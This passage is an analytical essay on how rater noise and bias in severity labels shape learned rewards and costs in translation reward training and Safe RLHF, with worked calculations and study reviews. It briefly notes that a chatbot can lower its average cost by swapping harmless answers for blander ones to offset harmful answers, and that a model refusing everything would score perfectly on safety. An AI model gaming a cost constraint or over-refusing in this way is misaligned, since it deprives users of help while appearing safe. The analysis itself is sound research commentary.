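The MQM weights were no better than skipping reward training. They are also applied differently than in the original scheme, which deducted 5 points for a major error of any length and 25 for an entire garbled segment. This map applies the penalty to each token, so a six-word major error carries a penalty of at least 30 points, and each token of a critical error carries a penalty of 25. A rater's decision about where an error ends, which had no effect on the original score, now changes the penalty.

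The best map lowers a word's reward by 4 points from correct to minor, 2 more from minor to major, and only 1 more from major to critical. These steps don't match any plausible scale of harm either. A system trained on them gains more by correcting a minor error than by turning a critical error into a major one. This may suit everyday translation, where most errors are small, but it would be an odd choice for medical instructions.

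Ramos and colleagues attribute their map's success to smooth transitions between rewards. But the reversed version of their map has equally smooth steps and scored 1.3 points lower, so the comparison doesn't isolate smoothness. The two maps also differ in sign and in where the largest step lies. Positive rewards for every word can encourage longer translations, and negative ones shorter translations. The overall size of the rewards also varies between maps, and the reward for a correct word ranges from −1 to 25. Any of these differences could explain part of the result.

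With the paper's own mapping from severity labels to rewards, token-level rewards did better than sentence-level rewards on most automatic measures. For Tower, a language model built for translation, the English–German COMET22 score on 2024 test data was 72.2 after ordinary fine-tuning, 72.7 with sentence-level xCOMET rewards and 74.7 with token-level rewards. But a character-overlap score fell by more than six points with token-level rewards on the two English–French datasets.

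The human evaluation was less decisive. Two professional translators scored 200 segments of NLLB's English–German output from 0 to 100. One gave the token-level system 66.9 and the sentence-level system 66.8, and the other gave them 56.1 and 57.6. Their scores for the human reference translations differed by 16 points, which was more than the difference either translator found between any two versions of the output. In a second test, with Tower and longer texts, the token-level system scored 2.3 points higher than the sentence-level one, and its advantage was clearest on the longest texts.

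### Does label noise matter here?

Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that severity feedback can be noisy, but their experiment doesn't measure the effect of the noise. They changed the numbers attached to the labels but took the labels from xCOMET throughout. A wrong label distorts the reward more when the weights are steeper, so noise may have contributed to the MQM map's poor results. The abrupt steps that the researchers blame may also have contributed.

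The binary map treats every error alike, so confusing a minor error with a major one has no effect on the reward. It scored only 0.1 lower than the MQM map, a difference too small to interpret without repeated runs. Knowing the severity of an error seems to have made almost no difference in that comparison. The paper's own map did much better than both, but there is no version of it that gives all errors the same positive reward, say 8 for a correct word and 3 for any wrong one. If that version had also scored about 87, the improvement would have had little to do with severity.

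To test the effect of random error, researchers could keep the map from severity labels to weights fixed, randomly switch a known share of major and minor labels, and retrain the system at several switching rates. To test rater bias, they could train one predictor on labels from strict raters and another on labels from lenient raters, then compare the translation systems trained with each predictor.

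Missed errors may harm training more than wrong severities do. Popov and colleagues found that xCOMET-XXL, a version of the same predictor, covered only 33% of the errors that the RATE translators marked in English–Russian translations. If the predictor misses errors at a similar rate during training, most of the words that an expert would object to receive the full reward for a correct word, whatever numbers the map assigns to minor and major errors.

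## Safe RLHF: from human harm labels to a learned cost

Chatbot developers also train models to predict human judgements of harm, and then train the chatbot to give answers that these models predict people will judge less harmful. They usually start from RLHF, in which a reward model learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

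When a worker gives a single preference between two answers, it has to cover both helpfulness and harm. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful, so the worker has to decide privately whether helpfulness or harm matters more. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected the two judgements separately. They used the helpfulness judgements to train the reward model and the harm judgements to train a second model, the cost model, whose score the chatbot must keep low. Unlike the translation raters, who called each error minor or major, the Safe RLHF workers never rated how severe a harm was, so any information about severity in the cost model's score has to come from simpler labels.

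### What the workers supplied

Workers first labelled each question and its answer together as safe or unsafe. "Safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories, which ranged from offensive language to terrorism and child abuse. They then compared two answers to the same prompt, judging separately which was more harmful and which was more helpful. Each prompt had 3 to 6 answers, which makes 3 to 15 pairs.

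The safe or unsafe label shows only whether a harm is serious enough to count as unsafe, not how serious it is. An answer with a swear word and an answer that explains how to build a bomb both get the label "unsafe".

The comparison does put two answers in order, but workers compared only answers to the same prompt, so nobody ranked the swearing against the bomb. The comparison also doesn't record how much worse one answer is. A worker gave the same response whether one answer was slightly ruder than the other or far more dangerous.

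### The loss, term by term

The cost model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number $C$. Training adjusts the model to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For a pair in which the worker ranked answer $a$ as more harmful than answer $b$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(C_a - C_b)\;-\;\log\sigma(s_a C_a)\;-\;\log\sigma(s_b C_b), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $s$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one.

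The first term covers the comparison and is small when $a$ has a much higher cost than $b$. The other two cover the labels and are small when unsafe answers have costs above zero and safe answers have costs below zero. Dai and colleagues describe zero as the cost of an imaginary answer exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, so each label works like a comparison with that answer.

Suppose $a$ is unsafe with a cost of 2 and $b$ is safe with a cost of −1. The three terms are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31. If the worker had ranked $b$ as the more harmful, the first term would be 3.05, and training would push the two costs together. In the second and third rounds of training, the researchers added a small penalty on the square of each cost, which stops costs from growing without limit.

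### Confidence and gravity

A high cost mostly reflects how reliably workers call an answer harmful. If a share $p$ of workers would call a certain kind of answer unsafe, the label terms alone are minimized when its cost is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. For example, if 95% of workers object to a crude insult but only 75% notice that a calm answer about medication recommends a dangerous dose, the insult gets a cost of about 2.9 and the medication answer gets about 1.1. Similarly, the comparison term widens the cost gap between two answers when workers rank one above the other more consistently.

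People are often more confident that a response is harmful when the harm is severe. For example, few would hesitate to label a bomb recipe harmful. The cost model also starts from a language model trained on a large amount of text, which may help it distinguish severe harms from mild ones. The cost could well correlate with severity, but the loss does not require it to.

### The constraint and the multiplier

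Ideally, the chatbot would earn as much reward as possible while every answer had a cost of zero or less. That rule needs only the sign of the cost, which is what the workers' labels provide. But reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues put a limit on the average instead:

$$\text{maximise } E[R(y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[C(y)] + d \le 0.$$

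Here $R$ is the reward, and the averages are over the chatbot's answers $y$. The researchers set $d$ to 0 in the first round and 3 in the next two, so the average cost had to be −3 or lower in the later rounds.

Unlike the ideal rule, an average depends on the size of the costs, which no worker supplied. Ninety-five refusals with a cost of −4 and five harmful answers with a cost of 10 average −3.3, which satisfies the constraint. The sizes also determine how much each harm counts relative to others. Replacing a refusal at −4 with an answer at 10 adds 14 to the total, while replacing it with an answer at 2 adds 6, so the constraint treats the first answer as about 2.3 times as bad as the second. For translation errors, Freitag and colleagues openly chose to count a major error as five minor ones. In Safe RLHF, the ratio comes from training and depends partly on how easily crowdworkers recognised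 each harm.

A multiplier $\lambda$ enforces the limit. The chatbot learns to maximise $J_R - \lambda J_C$, where $J_R$ is the average reward and $J_C$ is the average cost plus $d$, so $\lambda$ is the price of each point of cost. Training updates it repeatedly:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k J_C.$$

When $\lambda$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.04 (its value in the later rounds), an average cost two points over the limit raises $\lambda$ to 1.08. An average cost one point under the limit lowers $\lambda$ to 0.96, which gives helpfulness more influence.

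The multiplier $\lambda$ can compensate for the overall scale of the costs. If every cost and the limit were ten times as large, $\lambda$ could settle at a tenth of its value and the chatbot would learn the same behaviour. But $\lambda$ can't correct a wrong ratio between the costs of two harms, because it multiplies both by the same number.

The method reduced the share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful from 53.08% for the original model to 2.45% for the final model. This measure counts a rude answer the same as one that could get someone killed, so it doesn't show how severe the remaining harmful answers were.

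### How far the workers agreed

Crowdworkers agreed 66.53% of the time on safety and 69.00% on helpfulness when they judged the two separately, but 61.65% of the time when they had to give one overall preference. Separating the questions seems to have raised agreement, presumably because workers no longer had to weigh helpfulness against harm.

All three figures are percent agreement, and two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. Correcting for this gives kappas of about 0.33 for safety, 0.38 for helpfulness and 0.23 for the overall preference, all "fair" by the Landis and Koch bands. The paper doesn't specify whether the 66.53% for safety describes the safety labels or the harm comparisons. The kappa would be similar either way, because about half of the original model's answers were harmful, which puts chance agreement on the labels close to 50% too.

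A data annotation firm tested about 200 candidate annotators against the researchers' answer key and kept the 70 who scored at least 90%. The researchers then checked at least a tenth of every batch and accepted it only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they checked.

The 90% is hard to reconcile with the 66.53% agreement figure. If two workers each match a researcher on at least 90% of the same two-way choices, they must match each other on at least 80%. The two figures probably measure different things. Researchers who check a finished label may approve one they wouldn't have chosen themselves, as translators did when they left invented errors in place. The agreement figure may also include batches the researchers later sent back.

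The cost model ranked 74% to 76% of test pairs the way the workers had, depending on the round. This is higher than the workers' agreement with each other, but the comparison is as unfair as the one between a language model and a consensus label in MIT's pilot. If each pair has a right answer and each worker independently finds it 79% of the time, two workers will agree on 66.5% of pairs, while a perfect model will match a given worker on 79%. By this rough standard, a better model trained on the same labels could not have scored much higher than the cost model did.

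### Three severity levels

The same research group at Peking University later collected severity labels. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) published 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, each labeled safe or unsafe. The labels also cover 19 harm categories, and each unsafe pair has one of three severity levels.

| Level | Impact | Response needed |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight personal discomfort or a small, local effect on society; breaks no law | Simple personal measures |
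| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, or even death; may break the law, but usually has no severe long-term consequences | Government or professional help |
| Severe | Targets groups; may cause large-scale casualties, economic losses or environmental damage | National or international resources |

Killing one person is only "moderate" on this scale but would have been "severe" under CSET's old severity field. Each level also combines several tests (who suffers, whether anyone breaks the law, and who has to respond), and the same harm can meet the tests for different levels.

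One example in the guidelines conflicts with their definitions of severity. A student asks how to punish a classmate by force, and the chatbot suggests luring him into an alley and beating him with an iron rod. The guidelines class this as minor because the injuries are unlikely to be life-threatening, but the beating is a crime, and the definitions say a minor harm breaks no law. Annotators could therefore justify choosing minor from the example or moderate from the definitions. The examples of minor harm also include leaving a restaurant without paying and small-scale extortion online.

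The severity level may also depend more on the question than on the answer. Language models wrote about 78% of the prompts and were instructed to write one question at each level of harm. In one published case, a user asks how to break into a government database. Both answers received the label "severe", although they advise little more than sending deceptive emails and looking for known software flaws. A security expert might well think that neither answer makes such an attack more likely, even though the attack itself would be severe.

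### Annotation with GPT-4's suggestions

Ji and colleagues found that people labelled inconsistently even after extensive training, so they used GPT-4 to suggest a label and provide an analysis for each item. Annotators then made their own decision. GPT-4 also did the first round of quality checks.

Published agreement ranges from 82.3%, between crowdworkers and GPT-4, to 88.2%, between the project manager and the researchers. Crowdworkers agreed with the researchers 83.8% of the time. These figures are much higher than the earlier project's 66.53%, but they can't show how reliable the severity levels are, because they don't separate severity from the other labels, aren't corrected for chance, and don't compare crowdworkers with one another.

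GPT-4's suggestions could also make annotators agree more often without making their labels more accurate, as automatic suggestions can in translation. The researchers could have measured this by having some annotators label a shared sample without suggestions.

Ji and colleagues used the levels to train a moderation classifier, which screens conversations and estimates how severe any harm is. The table gives its precision, recall and F1 at each level. Precision is the share of the classifier's labels at a level that were right, recall is the share of items at that level that it found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

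| Level | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Moderate | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Severe | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The classifier missed more than half of the minor harms and over a third of the severe ones, even though its overall accuracy was 85%. It may have missed so many minor harms because they were rare. The false positive rates in the same table imply that they made up only about 3% of the test items, compared with roughly a fifth for moderate ones, and classifiers often do badly on rare classes even with perfect labels. The high miss rate therefore doesn't show that people disagree most about minor harm. A table of which levels the classifier confused would show how serious its errors were, since calling a severe harm "moderate" is a much smaller mistake than calling it "safe".

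### Whether the levels reach the cost model

The cost model's published loss doesn't include the severity levels. As in 2023, the only labels in the formula are +1 for unsafe and −1 for safe. The printed formula also omits the comparison term, probably by mistake, since the text describes a pairwise loss with label terms added.

The levels could still have an indirect influence, because the guidelines allow annotators to use them when deciding which of two answers is more harmful. A severe answer will presumably rank above a minor one, but the loss treats that pair exactly like a pair of severe answers where one is slightly worse. Subtracting a margin from $C_a - C_b$ in the first term, with a larger margin when the levels are further apart, could preserve this difference. Somebody would then have to choose the margins, which would amount to choosing severity weights.

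There is some evidence that the learned cost follows severity, even though the loss includes no severity grades. Ji and colleagues had people grade the safety of a set of answers and compared the grades with the cost scores. Answers with worse grades had higher costs on average, and the cost crossed zero at about the point where people's grades changed from unsafe to safe. This is encouraging, but averages can hide how often a grave harm gets a lower cost than a mild one, which is what matters for training.

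### When both answers are harmless

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) object in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the comparison term must give one of two answers a higher cost even when both are harmless. They argue that this can push a safe answer's cost above zero, where the answer counts as unsafe.

Their demonstration uses two safe answers. The safer one has a fixed cost of −0.9, and workers always rank the other as more harmful. Five answers can form ten pairs, so the loss includes the comparison term ten times and the label term five times. This loss is smallest when the second answer has a cost of about +0.1.

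However, the loss in Safe RLHF includes the label terms once for every pair, not once for every answer. With ten comparison terms and ten label terms, the second answer's best cost is −0.45, halfway between the first answer's cost and zero. Whenever the safer answer's cost is below zero, so is the other answer's best cost. A second demonstration reports a large loss for a pair that the cost model already ranks correctly, because it puts the safe answer where the formula expects the more harmful one. With the two in the right places, the comparison term is only 0.03.

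The objection still holds in a weaker form. The two harmless answers get different costs, and the constraint applies to the average cost. A chatbot can lower that average by replacing a harmless answer with a blander one, and the reduction can offset a harmful answer elsewhere.

Pandit and colleagues also tested the cost model against human experts, using 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF chatbot. The experts judged at least 714 of the answers safe. The cost model passed only 94, of which the experts judged 86 safe, so it must have scored at least 628 safe answers as harmful. In one example, it penalised an answer that told a novelist to call a locksmith.

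This is a serious failure if it is typical, but it is hard to reconcile with Dai and colleagues' tests, in which the cost model classified at least 84% of answers correctly in every round. The prompts were different, which may explain the discrepancy, and a misplaced cutoff could also produce such a result.

The alternative cost model, which learned only from safe or unsafe labels, did much better in this test. It rated 786 of the same answers safe, and the experts agreed on 714 of them. But it also started from a newer language model, trained on 2,500 specially chosen examples, and followed a different rule for what counts as unsafe, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from dropping the pairwise term. Dai and colleagues had tried something similar, using a safety classifier's score as the cost, and found it reduced harm much less than their full method.

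Dropping the comparisons would also remove the only input that ranks harms. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that a yes-or-no label can't express degrees of harm and suggest severity scales as future work.

### Relabelling borderline prompts

Without the comparisons, the learned cost depends entirely on the safe or unsafe label, and a relabelling exercise gives some idea of how stable that label is near the boundary. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had six university students relabel prompts from WildGuardMix, a public dataset for training safety classifiers, without seeing the original labels. The students' binary label differed from the original for 27.5% of the prompts. Of all the prompts, 15.2% changed from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe.

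The researchers deliberately chose difficult prompts. They trained three classifiers on a separate part of the dataset and kept only prompts with an average predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Many prompts in that range are ambiguous, and their original labels are probably wrong more often than those of other prompts, so the 27.5% is weak evidence about the rest of WildGuardMix. The original labels also appear to have come from automated labelling, so the figure doesn't measure disagreement between two groups of people.

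The students didn't agree closely with each other either. Their four levels ran from "completely safe" to "completely harmful", with two uncertain levels between them. The scale measured certainty, not severity, so a student who was sure that a prompt asked for a mild insult could choose "completely harmful". After the researchers merged the levels into safe and harmful, Cohen's kappa was 0.55 on the 225 prompts that more than one student had labelled. If about half of the labels were harmful, two students would have disagreed on about 22% of prompts. One would therefore expect much of the 27.5% if another student had labelled the prompts again.

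Of the prompts that the dataset had marked safe, students judged 18.7% of the adversarial ones harmful, compared with 7.0% of the others. Many adversarial prompts hide a request inside a story or a role-playing game, and Ferrao and colleagues suggest that people recognise these disguised requests better than automated labellers do.

They also trained otherwise identical classifiers on the two sets of labels, and average F1 on held-out data rose from 0.800 to 0.811 with the students' labels. The students' labels were probably somewhat better overall, but a gain this small can't show which label is right for any particular prompt.

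## How rating errors change the cost a system learns

Changing more than a quarter of the labels on borderline WildGuardMix prompts barely affected a classifier's score. A wrong label can do much more damage when a developer attaches costs to labels. How much damage it does depends on whether the costs come from fixed weights, comparisons between answers, or a cutoff between safe and unsafe.

### A false alarm worth 1,000 points

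In an invented example, a system produces 1,000 outputs. Of these, 900 are harmless and have a cost of 0, 90 are minor errors with a cost of 1 point each, 9 are serious errors with a cost of 10 each, and one is a catastrophe with a cost of 1,000. The total cost is 1,180 points, an average of 1.18 per output, and the catastrophe accounts for about 85% of the total.

If raters mislabel 1% of the minor errors as catastrophic, an average of 0.9 outputs gain 999 points each, and the average cost rises to about 2.08. If they instead grade the catastrophe as serious 30% of the time, the average falls to about 0.88. The 1% error rate has the larger effect because there are 90 minor errors for every catastrophe.

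The table repeats both calculations with flatter weights. The second row uses the weights 1, 5 and 25 from the MQM severity map for translation, and the third uses those in the original MQM guidance.

| Weights (minor, serious, catastrophic) | Correct average | 1% of minor errors labelled catastrophic | Catastrophe missed 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.11 | +2% | −0.3% |
| 1, 5, 25 | 0.16 | +14% | −4% |
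| 1, 10, 100 | 0.28 | +32% | −10% |
| 1, 10, 1,000 | 1.18 | +76% | −25% |

The effect on training can be worse than the effect on the average. If raters mislabel 1% of minor errors as catastrophic, a model that learns to predict the average labelled cost would give a minor error $0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 10.99$ points, slightly more than the 10 for a serious one. A system trained on those predictions would do better by making a serious error than a minor one. If raters also mislabel 1% of serious errors as catastrophic, a serious error rises to 19.9 points and the order is right again, but a minor error then gets more than half as many points as a serious one, instead of a tenth.

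With steep weights, chance also affects the average. At a 1% error rate, about 40% of batches of 1,000 outputs would contain no false catastrophe, and about 23% would contain two or more, which pushes the average above 3. A developer who compares two systems on one batch each could easily pick the worse one.

Flat weights avoid these problems, but with weights of 1, 2 and 3, a system gains more by removing four minor errors than by preventing one catastrophe. If a catastrophe is a thousand times as bad as a minor error, checking the "catastrophic" labels is a better response to noise than weighting a catastrophe as only three times as bad.

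### Jurors and dollars

Developers could avoid choosing weights by asking raters to put a number on how bad each harm is. A study of punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant rather than compensate the victim, suggests this would make the ratings much noisier. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) found that people largely agreed on how outrageous a company's behaviour was and how severely to punish it, but gave erratic answers in dollars. The details here come from *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997), a companion paper for lawyers.

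The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas. Each read ten cases in which an injured customer sued a firm and had already won $200,000 in compensation. On scales from 0 to 6, one group rated how outrageous the firm's behaviour was and another rated how much to punish the firm. A third group set the punitive damages in dollars. The cases came in 28 versions that varied the size of the firm and the harm to the customer.

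The researchers then simulated juries by drawing 12 responses to a case at random and taking the median as the verdict. They did this for all 28 versions, repeated the process many times, and calculated how well one set of verdicts matched another.

| Response | Correlation, juries of 12 | Correlation, juries of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment, 0 to 6 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
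| Dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 |

In one case against a large firm, the middle 95% of simulated awards ran from $175,000 to $12.5 million. Sunstein and colleagues explain this spread with a finding from laboratory studies of loudness and brightness. When people rate things on a scale with no upper limit and no reference point, each person picks their own starting number. One person might rate two sounds 10 and 25 while another rates them 200 and 500, so their ratios match but their numbers can't be meaningfully combined.

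The correlation for dollars is low partly because a few enormous awards dominate it. The researchers accept that awards are fairly predictable on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally, but reply that defendants have to pay in dollars. The same point applies to training, because a system that minimises average cost responds to the cost itself, not its logarithm.

The jurors also never deliberated, and all the cases concerned dangerous products. Exxon, which had an obvious interest in the subject, paid for the study.

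Sunstein and colleagues tested a remedy in which jurors rate punishment from 0 to 6 and a formula converts the rating into dollars. They derived the formula from the whole sample's responses, separately for medium and large firms. In 25 of the 28 case versions, the converted ratings were closer to the sample's median award than the awards juries set directly in dollars, and the error was typically less than half as large. The researchers fitted the formula to the same cases they tested it on, which probably makes it look slightly more accurate than it is.

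In MQM, similarly, raters choose a level and a fixed table converts it to points. This removes the noise that comes from each rater using their own starting number, but someone still has to justify the table. The jury formula reproduces the median respondent's award, which may be far from the amount that would deter a company. Sunstein and colleagues suggest that experts could set the conversion if the public's dollar amounts seem a poor guide.

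### What a comparison can't record

In Safe RLHF, workers only label answers safe or unsafe and choose the more harmful of two. They don't assign numbers or severity levels, so a false label can't add 1,000 points. The drawback is that the size of the learned cost gap between two answers depends on how consistently workers choose the same one as more harmful.

Suppose that workers call answer $a$ more harmful than answer $b$ with probability $q$. Over many similar pairs, the comparison term in the loss is smallest when

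$$C_a - C_b = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The workers' agreement on safety, 66.53%, gives a rough idea of how wide the gaps can be. Assume that every pair has a right answer, that the figure describes comparisons, and that each worker independently gets a share $e$ of them wrong. Two workers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.6653, \qquad e \approx 0.2125.$$

When each worker is right 78.75% of the time, the comparison term pushes the gap for every pair towards $\ln(0.7875/0.2125)$, or about 1.31. This target would be the same for two rude answers as for a vague warning paired with a working bomb recipe.

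The safe and unsafe labels change this figure because each acts as a comparison with an answer on the boundary. If workers make errors at the same rate on those labels as on comparisons, the full loss for a pair of unsafe answers is smallest when their costs are about 1.83 and 0.91, so the worse answer has twice the cost of the other, whatever the two harms are. For one safe and one unsafe answer, the costs are about −0.91 and +0.91.

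The costs a real model learns will vary more than this. Workers presumably make fewer errors on obvious pairs than on subtle ones, and the 66.53% includes both kinds of pair. A cost model can also memorise the single label each pair received, and then only the small penalty on large costs in the loss keeps the gap from growing. But neither effect adds information about how much worse one harm is than another.

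### Strict workers and the zero point

If a strict worker sees every answer as slightly worse than a lenient worker does, both can still rank any two answers the same way. A steady rater bias therefore has little effect on comparisons, but it does affect the safe and unsafe labels. Those labels set the point where the cost is zero, which the training constraint depends on.

Assume that a panel's strictness raises every learned cost by $\delta$. The constraint then becomes

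$$E[C] + \delta + d \le 0,$$

where $C$ is the cost that an unbiased panel would have produced. A strict panel has the same effect as a larger safety margin $d$, and a lenient panel the same effect as a smaller one.

Suppose that Dai and colleagues' later setting of $d=3$ applies, that refusals cost −4 and that harmful answers cost 10. The chatbot earns more reward for harmful answers and gives as many as the constraint allows. That share is

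$$h = \frac{1-\delta}{14}.$$

With ratings from an unbiased panel, the constraint allows 7.1% of answers to be harmful. It allows 14.3% if the panel is one point too lenient and none if the panel is one point too strict. If the panel is even stricter, the chatbot can't meet the constraint even by refusing everything, so the multiplier keeps rising until helpfulness has almost no weight.

A one-point shift isn't extreme. It means that if half of one panel would call an answer unsafe, 73% of the other would. In the toxicity dataset, the odds of flagging a comment were 1.84 times as high for people to whom religion was very important as for those to whom it wasn't. If that ratio carried over to safety labels, replacing one group with the other would shift costs by $\ln 1.84$, or 0.61, and the permitted share in this example would fall from 7.1% to 2.8%.

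A developer can avoid the problem by using a fixed penalty instead of a constraint. If $\lambda$ never changes, adding the same amount to the cost of every answer doesn't change how the answers rank against each other. But a fixed penalty gives no assurance about average harm, and providing that assurance is the reason for having a constraint.

Random errors that are equally common in both directions pull costs towards zero without moving the zero point. If workers got 21% of all labels wrong, the label terms would give even the safest refusal a cost of about −1.31, and no chatbot could satisfy a limit of −3. Under the label terms, a cost of −3 requires an answer that fewer than 5% of workers would call unsafe. So either workers were much more reliable on plain refusals than on the average item, or the model's costs don't correspond closely to the workers' error rates.

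Errors that are more common in one direction do act like a bias. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer is truly unsafe, $\mu$ the share of unsafe answers that workers label safe, and $\nu$ the share of safe answers that they label unsafe. Then

$$P(\text{labelled unsafe}) = (1-\mu-\nu)\,p + \nu.$$

If workers miss 30% of unsafe answers and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, an answer with a 50% chance of being unsafe gets the "unsafe" label only 37.5% of the time. A model that blocks answers only when the predicted chance of an "unsafe" label is at least 50% lets through every answer whose true probability of being unsafe is below 69%.

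### Correcting for known error rates

In that equation, the share of "unsafe" labels always rises with the true probability, as long as $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the same for all answers and add up to less than 1. Enough noisy labels therefore still rank answers correctly. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper about classifying particles, makes this point and concludes that the only difficulty is finding the right cutoff.

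Tripathi (2019), in *Cost Sensitive Learning in the Presence of Symmetric Label Noise*, shows that when a system's two kinds of mistake have unequal costs, label errors can cause problems even if they are equally common in both directions. For example, if letting through an unsafe answer is nine times as bad as blocking a safe one, a filter should block any answer with more than a 10% chance of being unsafe. But if workers mislabel 20% of safe answers and 20% of unsafe ones, every answer has at least a 20% chance of being labeled unsafe, so a filter that applies the 10% cutoff to the labels blocks everything. The correct cutoff is a 26% chance of being labeled unsafe. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the cutoff would be 50% with or without the label errors.

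Another approach is to correct the loss itself. The standard reference is *Learning with Noisy Labels* by Natarajan and colleagues, one of the earlier works listed in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014). Let $\ell_1$ be the model's loss if the answer is unsafe and $\ell_0$ its loss if the answer is safe. The corrected losses for the two possible labels are

$$\tilde\ell_1 = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_1 - \mu\,\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu}, \qquad \tilde\ell_0 = \frac{(1-\mu)\,\ell_0 - \nu\,\ell_1}{1-\mu-\nu}.$$

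Suppose the model gives an answer a fairly high probability of being unsafe, so that $\ell_1$ is 0.1 and $\ell_0$ is 2.3. With the same error rates of 30% and 5%, the corrected loss is −0.92 if a worker labels the answer unsafe and 2.47 if a worker labels it safe. If the answer really is unsafe, workers label it unsafe 70% of the time and safe 30% of the time, so the corrected loss averages 0.1, the same as the loss with a correct label.

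The corrected loss is guaranteed to be right on average if the error rates are right, but the correction doesn't identify which labels are wrong. It also magnifies random variation, because the gap between the two possible losses grows by a factor of $1/(1-\mu-\nu)$. That factor is 1.7 when both error rates, $\mu$ and $\nu$, are 21%, and 10 when both are 45%.

The correction needs $\mu$ and $\nu$, which a developer can estimate only by comparing ordinary labels with trusted ones. A severity scale with five levels has 20 such rates, one for each way of confusing one level with another. With steep weights, the result may depend on one that is very hard to estimate. If experts recheck 1,000 minor errors and the true rate of "catastrophic" labels among them is 1%, they will find about 10 such labels, give or take 6. In the first example, an error of 0.6 percentage points in that rate changes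 the corrected average by about 0.54, nearly half the true value of 1.18.

The formulas also assume that each answer has a true label. If 30% of workers call an answer safe because they define harm differently, the correction treats their view as a 30% error rate and removes it.

### CleanRM

Workers are unlikely to make errors at the same rate on every answer, and in *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to estimate separate rates for each one. Their method needs a small set of trusted labels, which made up 5% of the training data in their experiments. A neural network predicts $\mu$ and $\nu$ for each of the other answers, and the researchers use these rates to estimate the true label from the noisy one. They train the network so that the text and estimated labels of these answers, taken together, match the trusted set as closely as possible. They then train the reward model with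 the corrected loss above, using the predicted rates in place of fixed ones.

Pan and colleagues created artificial noise in three existing datasets by treating the labels as correct and flipping some of them at random. A model trained on the original labels determined how likely each one was to flip. One of the datasets was PKU-SafeRLHF, whose four severity grades, from 0 for safe to 3 for severe, were reduced to two classes. People had chosen those grades with the help of GPT-4's suggestions, and any mistakes they made were treated as correct labels in the experiment, including in the test data.

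On PKU-SafeRLHF, a reward model trained on the noisy labels explained 65% of the variance in the test labels. CleanRM explained 80%, and TrainRef, the next best correction method, explained 77%. CleanRM also had the lowest mean squared error, though five other methods had a lower mean absolute error. When CleanRM used one error rate for all answers instead of separate rates, it explained only 69%. That supports separate rates, but the researchers had deliberately made the noise vary from answer to answer. Human errors may follow a pattern that a network can't infer from the text.

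Pan and colleagues then used the reward models to train two chatbots and tested them with prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The safety scores range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Chatbot and test | No correction | TrainRef | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HarmBench | 0.665 | 0.749 | 0.794 |
| Qwen3-8B, FFT | 0.287 | 0.443 | 0.515 |
| Qwen3-8B, DAN | 0.595 | 0.678 | 0.750 |
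| LLaMA3.1-8B, HarmBench | 0.522 | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B, FFT | 0.399 | 0.559 | 0.582 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B, DAN | 0.463 | 0.540 | 0.575 |

CleanRM did best in all six rows, and its improvement over no correction is large enough to suggest that label noise can make a chatbot considerably less safe. But the comparison lacks a chatbot trained on the original labels, so it doesn't show how much of the lost safety the correction restored. A language model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, judged each answer safe or unsafe and counted refusals as safe, so a chatbot that refused everything would score 1. The safety tests don't measure whether the corrected chatbots became less helpful.

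The paper's main example of noise is also questionable. In it, one answer offers practical help and the other empathy, and annotators who value emotional support may prefer the second "even when the true preference favors the former". This resembles the disagreement between the three psychiatrists, where it was unclear that anyone was mistaken. CleanRM would learn to override annotators who disagree with the people who supplied the trusted 5%.

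No experiment described so far confuses severity levels at known rates and then trains a chatbot or translation system on the result. The closest is Pan and colleagues' test of CleanRM, which still explained more than 80% of the variance when they raised the flip rate on the PKU-SafeRLHF labels from 5% to 20%. But they tested only the reward model and did not train a chatbot at each rate. They also merged the grades into two classes, which removes any confusion between levels on the same side of the cut. The serious mistake in the first example, a minor error labelled catastrophic, requires at least three levels and unequal weights.

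### How many raters?

Averaging is the simplest way to reduce random error. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability $R_k$ of an average of $k$ ratings from the reliability $r$ of one:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}.$$

The psychiatrists' severity ratings have a single-rater ICC of 0.186, so the formula gives a reliability of 0.795 for 17 raters and 0.804 for 18. Reaching 0.80 would therefore take 18 psychiatrists and 6,480 severity ratings for the 360 answers, instead of 1,080 ratings. Reaching 0.90 would take 40 psychiatrists.

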